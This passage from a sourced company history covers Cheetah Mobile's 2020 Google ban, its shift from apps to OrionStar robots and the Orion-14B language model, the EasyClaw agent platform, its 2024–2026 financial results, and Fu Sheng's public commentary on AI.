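On 20 February 2020, Google disabled Cheetah Mobile's accounts in its app store and in two of its advertising services. BuzzFeed News' *Google Has Banned Almost 600 Apps For Pushing “Disruptive” Ads* reported that all of the company's roughly 45 apps had disappeared from the store. They were part of a larger removal. Google's *Disruptive ads enforcement and our new approach* (2020), which names no developers, reported that nearly 600 apps had broken its rules against ads that appear unexpectedly or get in the way of using the phone, such as a full-screen ad that pops up when someone tries to make a call.

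Google told Cheetah Mobile that some of the company's apps had broken Google's policies and produced "certain invalid traffic". This was a different offence from click injection, although both could make advertisers pay for worthless clicks. Per Bjorke, the Google manager responsible for the quality of advertising traffic, told BuzzFeed News that developers got a warning for a first offence and a stronger penalty if they repeated it. He would not discuss particular companies, so it is unclear how many warnings Cheetah Mobile had received.

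The shares fell 17% the next day, CnTechPost reported in *Chinese tech firm Cheetah Mobile shares plunge 17% after Google ban* (2020). In its annual report that spring, Cheetah Mobile acknowledged that the ban had hurt its ability to attract users and earn money from Google, but did not quantify the loss. It disclosed that Google had been its largest customer since 2017 and accounted for 21.9% of revenue in 2019, or about 786 million yuan, including purchases that players made in its games. The company also lost the store where most of its foreign users had found Clean Master.

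Revenue fell by more than three quarters between 2019 and 2021, to about 780 million yuan, less than a sixth of its peak. The 2021 figure is an estimate based on Cheetah Mobile (2023), which reported revenue of 884.1 million yuan for 2022, up around 13%. The company also came to rely less on advertising. In its results for the third quarter of 2021, when revenue was 196.1 million yuan, Cheetah Mobile (2021) quoted Fu as saying that the internet business now earned money from subscriptions as well as advertisements.

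In September 2022, the month of the SEC settlement, Cheetah Mobile changed its ADSs so that each represented fifty ordinary shares instead of ten, according to Cheetah Mobile (2023). The change did not affect the company's value but should have made each ADS worth five times as much. Companies usually do this when their share price has fallen very low.

### What the robots did and what they sold

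Fu could keep funding robots because Cheetah Mobile had savings from its app years. At the end of 2019, the company still held 2.35 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments.

Cheetah Mobile's first products with OrionStar were for consumers. In March 2018, it released Cheetah Voicepod, a smart speaker that used OrionStar's voice operating system to play music, set alarms and help with online shopping. A month later, it released Cheetah Translator, a handheld device that translated speech between Chinese and languages such as English, Japanese and Korean. The translator used both a Microsoft translation engine and OrionStar's own.

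Cheetah GreetBot, a reception robot for businesses, followed in November 2018. It worked as a guide in museums, a receptionist in hospitals and schools, and a sales assistant in convenience stores. Visitors to shopping malls in large Chinese cities could ask it aloud where to find a shop, restaurant or cinema. When Covid-19 broke out, Cheetah Mobile supplied robots to some Chinese hospitals to relieve short-staffed medical teams and reduce the risk of infection.

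These uses show that the robots had found paying customers or at least trial sites, but sales were small. OrionStar's sales to Cheetah Mobile rose from 9.1 million yuan in 2018 to 98.2 million in 2019, but Cheetah Mobile was a distributor and part-owner of OrionStar, and Fu Sheng controlled both companies. Revenue from Cheetah Mobile's own customers is a better measure of demand. Its "AI and others" category brought in 143.1 million yuan in 2019, 4% of total revenue, and may include more than robots, since the category existed before OrionStar did. The 2019 annual report described rising demand for robots during the epidemic but warned that they would not bring in significant revenue in the near term.

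Cheetah Mobile (2022) reported an operating loss of 104.1 million yuan for AI and others in the first half of 2022, down from 122.1 million a year earlier. The internet business lost 18.1 million, so AI now accounted for 85% of the two businesses' combined operating loss. Gains on investments offset part of these losses, and the net loss for shareholders was 72.6 million yuan. OrionStar was still a separate company, so these figures exclude any operating losses it had.

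## 2023 to 2026: language models, robots and public commentary on AI

Cheetah Mobile took control of the robot maker OrionStar in December 2023 and took on its losses. Cheetah Mobile (2023) announced that it had paid about $37.6 million in cash for 35.17% of OrionStar, adding to the 37.74% it already held. Fu was one of the sellers, receiving about $1.1 million and ceasing to be a direct shareholder. The board and its audit committee approved the deal.

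At the average price, $1.1 million is the value of about 1% of OrionStar, surprisingly little for a founder who had controlled the company. Fu may have given up shares in earlier funding rounds, held more through other companies or accepted less per share than the other sellers.

The price valued OrionStar at roughly $107 million. In January 2024 Cheetah Mobile invested a further $16.7 million and converted its 2021 loan of 100 million yuan into shares. A fund put in another 150 million yuan. Cheetah Mobile owned 49.5% of the fund, alongside an industrial guidance fund from the city of Jiujiang. OrionStar raised about 369 million yuan in all, according to the technology news site TMTPost, and roughly four-fifths came from Cheetah Mobile, directly or through the fund.

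Cheetah Mobile expected the round to leave it with 72.10% of OrionStar directly, and 73.95% including its part of the fund's stake. These figures imply that the fund received about 3.7% of OrionStar at a valuation of around $560 million, five times the December price. The two prices are hard to compare, because the fund may have received shares with better terms, such as a right to sell them back. But they give little reason to suspect that Fu used the listed company to cash out of OrionStar at a high price.

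Fu presented the purchase as the next step after the Cheetah browser on PCs and Clean Master on phones. He said Cheetah Mobile knew how to make simple tools, and OrionStar had seven years of AI research and a network for selling to businesses. OrionStar also had Juyan, a service launched in early 2023 to help companies use large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

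### Orion-14B

OrionStar published its own language model in January 2024. Its technical paper, *Orion-14B* (2024), describes a model with 14.4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OrionStar used the design of Meta's LLaMA 2 with small changes and trained the model on 2.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 90% of the text was English or Chinese, and more than 5% was Japanese or Korean. The languages suited OrionStar's business, since it had recently signed large customers in Japan and South Korea.

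OrionStar trained the model on 88 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have taken about ten weeks at the speed it reported. Training started with web pages and news articles, then added more textbooks and academic papers, and finally source code. OrionStar believed it was the first to train a large language model on such a schedule, and it credited the schedule for results that matched those of models trained on slightly more text. It did not report training the same model on shuffled text for comparison, so the benefit of the ordering is uncertain.

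Orion-14B did well against other open models of its size. It narrowly beat Alibaba's Qwen-14B on most of the main exam-style tests, and on Japanese and Korean it also beat Yi-34B, a model more than twice as large. The chat version was less impressive, scoring 61.7 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, against 66.4 for Qwen's chat model. But when fourteen people compared three chat models' answers to 3,562 questions, Orion's won 1,172 comparisons and Qwen's won 1,101.

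The most useful part of the paper is an experiment on how easily a company can inflate such scores. OrionStar had filtered its training data to remove text resembling the test questions. It then trained a second version, Orion-14B-Exam, on a further 200 billion tokens that included some of the removed text, but no exact copies of the questions.

| Test | Qwen-14B | Orion-14B | Orion-14B-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
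| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 71.7 | 72.9 | 92.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 67.9 | 69.9 | 85.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.2 | 78.5 | 85.8 |

The second version scored higher on MMLU than the 83 that OrionStar lists for GPT-4, but it was slightly worse than the original at predicting recent text from the internet. OrionStar warned readers against relying on leaderboards, and that warning also applies to its own lead of one or two points over Qwen.

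OrionStar released the models and their code for public use. Besides the base and chat models, it released versions for long documents, cheaper hardware, answering questions from a company's files, and operating other software. The last was an early step towards AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

### From models to agents

When OrionStar raised its new funding in January 2024, Fu said it would continue to invest in language-model research. That June he announced that Cheetah Mobile would shift from consumers to businesses and build custom language-model applications using each customer's own data. By March 2026 the company had given up competing over the models themselves, Fu told investors in Cheetah Mobile's *Q4 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call, the chief financial officer, Thomas Ren, said that using open-source software and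 other companies' models kept costs down.

The main product of this approach is EasyClaw, a platform where users create agents for office work. It runs on an open-source framework that the transcript calls "OpenCloud", almost certainly a mishearing of OpenClaw. Fu had experimented with the framework over the Chinese New Year holiday, starting with a single agent that could barely do basic tasks and ending with a team of agents that wrote and sent personal greetings to more than 600 colleagues. An AI agent presented management's prepared remarks on the call.

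Cheetah Mobile is adding EasyClaw to its PC programs to attract paying subscribers, and to its robots so that customers can program them in ordinary language. Fu said use was growing but gave no user numbers, and the company said its income from EasyClaw was at an early stage.

### UFACTORY and the robot business

On 29 July 2025 Cheetah Mobile bought UFACTORY, a maker of lightweight robotic arms. Most of the arms go abroad, to research institutions and engineering teams that want equipment they can modify. OrionStar's voice robots, which do reception work like GreetBot's, serve a different market, mostly in China.

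Most of the growth in robot revenue came from the purchase. Robot revenue rose 93.6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, to about 58 million yuan. Fu said the arms made up a "high single digit" percentage of the company's total revenue, or between 22 million and 28 million yuan, and Cheetah Mobile had not owned that business a year earlier. Without the arms, robot revenue grew by about a fifth at most. Fu also said that sales of voice robots in China had doubled year on year for three quarters in a row, so revenue from the company's other robots must have fallen.

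Fu's newest robot is a wheelchair that steers itself around obstacles, using the navigation technology from the service robots. It has a carbon-fibre body and weighs 15 kilograms. Cheetah Mobile plans to sell it in Western Europe and North America through established wheelchair brands, which will handle distribution and repairs. The company expected the first shipments in the second quarter of 2026.

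### Results from 2024 to 2026

Cheetah Mobile's revenue recovered in these years, but in 2024 it was still below its 2022 level of 884.1 million yuan (Cheetah Mobile, 2026).

| Million yuan | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 806.9 | 1,150.4 |
| Internet business | 517.2 | 615.3 |
| AI and others | 289.7 | 535.2 |
| Adjusted operating profit, internet business | 62.8 | 114.9 |
| Adjusted operating loss, AI and others | –474.0 | –274.5 |
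| Operating loss | –437.3 | –179.4 |
| Net loss for shareholders | –617.6 | –257.7 |

In its 2025 results, the company highlighted that "AI and others" had reached 46.5% of revenue, but robots made up only 27% of that category. Much of the rest came from placing advertisements abroad for Chinese companies and helping businesses manage their cloud computing.

Fu called 2025 a turning point because Cheetah Mobile made an operating profit of 14.2 million yuan, its first for a full year since 2019, on a measure that excludes 193.7 million yuan of costs. A small part of those costs was pay in shares, and the rest was the declining value of businesses and technology the company had bought. Since Fu's plan depends on buying companies like OrionStar and UFACTORY, the ordinary operating loss of 179.4 million yuan is the fairer measure of the plan's progress. That loss was still less than half of 2024's.

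The recovery stalled in 2026. Cheetah Mobile (2026) reported on 4 December that third-quarter revenue had fallen 16.1% from a year earlier, to 241.0 million yuan. Its revenue from placing advertisements fell 64.5% after a large global advertising platform changed its rebates. Fu had faced the same problem in 2015, when a partner's new payment formula cut income from phone apps.

Robotics and other revenue grew 48.3% to 62.2 million yuan, and the segment's adjusted operating loss narrowed from 46.1 million to 23.9 million. The UFACTORY acquisition distorts this comparison less, because Cheetah Mobile already owned UFACTORY for two of the three months in the 2025 quarter. The company as a whole had an operating loss of 39.6 million yuan, and reported net income of 63.4 million only because it sold a stake in a games-related company. It held 1.39 billion yuan in cash, enough to fund losses of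 this size for years.

### How Fu became a commentator on AI

Fu had an audience well before ChatGPT. In the mobile-internet years he was known for advising founders to put everything into one narrow product, as he had done with Clean Master. He also mentored a group of founders called 傅盛战队, or "Team Fu Sheng". Lei Jun once called him one of China's three best makers of client software. Fu declared himself "All in AI" in 2016, and in November 2019 he appeared at a technology conference covered in Fortune's *Cheetah Mobile’s Robots May Soon Be at a Karaoke Bar Near You* (2019).

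Fu's best-known argument about AI began in 2023, when Allen Zhu Xiaohu (朱啸虎), managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, told a conference in Beijing that ChatGPT might be a curse for AI start-ups. Zhu said it could do many of the things they offered better than they could. Fu replied in an online comment that Zhu was "fearlessly ignorant" of the business ChatGPT would make possible. According to Jiang's *Amid China's AI investment fever*, the exchange set off a wider debate among Chinese founders and investors. By May 2023, China had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters, and many people were wondering who would make money from them.

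In an interview published by Huawei, Zhu said every company could benefit from ChatGPT, and described one whose system learned a personnel manager's answers in two days, after which the manager lost the job. He thought a start-up could add very little to such a powerful product, while established companies could simply add it to what they already sold. Fu's insult did not address this argument, but his later position does. He told investors in March 2026 that the advantage lies in the systems built on top of a model, which divide up the work, choose the tools and control the cost. EasyClaw is a test of that idea, but even its success would not prove Zhu wrong about start-ups, because Cheetah Mobile is an established company with PC users to sell to.

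The two men met again on 8 May 2024 at an investment conference. Fu said risk and reward rise together in technology, and that an investor who avoids risk will miss companies like Toutiao, the news app on which ByteDance built its business. Sina Technology described this as hitting a sore point, because Zhu had once judged Toutiao unsuitable for investment. Still, one missed investment is weak evidence about whether start-ups can profit from language models.

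Fu also argued for boldness in a speech summarised by moomoo, a stock-trading platform. He said ChatGPT was a victory of belief in technology rather than of technology itself. In his account, OpenAI had trusted that a model given enough text would suddenly begin to understand language, as a child does, and had been willing to spend money before it knew the result.

By 2026 he was reaching the public through talks, interviews, livestreams and a WeChat video channel. Viewers often asked whether he ran training courses. In an interview that 虎嗅网 republished, he said that wanting to sit in a class was out of date because people could now ask an AI their questions. He had also revived Team Fu Sheng as a contest for young people. At the final in May 2026, teenagers had twelve hours to build apps and robots. He hopes the contestants will work with his company and is willing to invest in the best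 of them.

### His claims and his business

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024, Fu said that companies paying for closed language models were paying a "stupid tax". The maker of a closed model sells access to it but does not release it, while an open-weight model can be downloaded and adapted by others. Fu accepted that closed models were somewhat better and that no open model had matched GPT-4 overall. But he argued that open models were good enough for most business uses, cost less and kept a customer's data private. He complained about companies that spent millions a year on a showpiece their staff could not use.

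He had announced a month earlier that Cheetah Mobile would build custom applications for businesses, and customers who saved money on the model had more to spend on such work. The argument was still reasonable, and open models have since improved greatly. 陈龙 (2026), in the Caixin column *大模型产业的开源与闭源之争*, writes that five open models released around July 2026 each matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on coding and agent tasks. But the same column describes Anthropic's revenue jumping month after month earlier in the year, so many customers evidently found a closed model worth paying for. Fu's position has also changed. In March 2026 he said his products drew on "open ecosystems and leading APIs", and companies usually sell access to closed models through APIs.

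Fu's forecast about the pace of AI progress now looks wrong. At the same 2024 conference, he took GPT-5's delay as a sign that developers were struggling to build ever larger models because they had too little data and electricity. He called the slowdown good for his company because it gave application developers time. By May 2026, he was citing GPT-5.5 as a model that anyone with $20 could use on the same terms as Bill Gates.

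Fu was more cautious about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can, than his company was in its announcements. The company referred to "the AGI era" as if it had begun, but in July 2024 Fu rejected the idea that AGI applications might be a year away. In 2026 he called AI the greatest technological revolution in history, comparable only to the steam engine and the printing press, and said it could replace intellectual as well as physical work.

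He expects agents to change companies first. In a June 2026 interview clip, he told ifeng Finance how he was remaking Cheetah Mobile. He said the head of a company must use AI personally, then persuade the staff, then require everyone, including administrators, to write code with it, and finally set up a separate unit led by young people. He admitted the administrators' programs were crude, but said some of them worked. He also claimed that people who had never learned to program had handed in more practical work than the programmers. He is the only source for this, and he sells a product for getting office staff to build their own agents.

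In another clip, ifeng Finance asked him who was safe from replacement. Fu said AI would never replace people with "boss thinking", who can take a project from a user's need through to delivery. He said a single skill, such as programming or making slides, no longer amounted to a job. His claim that AI would "never" replace such people is hard to reconcile with his description of EasyClaw three months earlier, when he told investors that agents could automate whole workflows.

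Fu's remarks about safety in these years concern customers' data and the reliability of his robots. He has made no known statements on regulating AI or on the danger of losing control of it, so his views on both are unknown. Zhou Hongyi, who also comments on AI, told TMTPost in October 2026 that loss of control was inevitable.

Fu has been most consistent about humanoid robots. In 2024 he said they would take much longer to become useful than robots on wheels, and that cars had not needed to look like horses. In ifeng Finance's *不想做人形机器人，就拒绝了中国99%的投资人* (2026), he said humanoids might earn money as performers but would not do real work for another three to five years. This view favours the wheeled robots, arms and wheelchairs he sells, but an investor had told him that by refusing to build humanoids he was turning away 99% of the investors in China. Fu replied that he knew his company and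 the industry too well to build them, and that Cheetah Mobile could not withstand any more upheaval.
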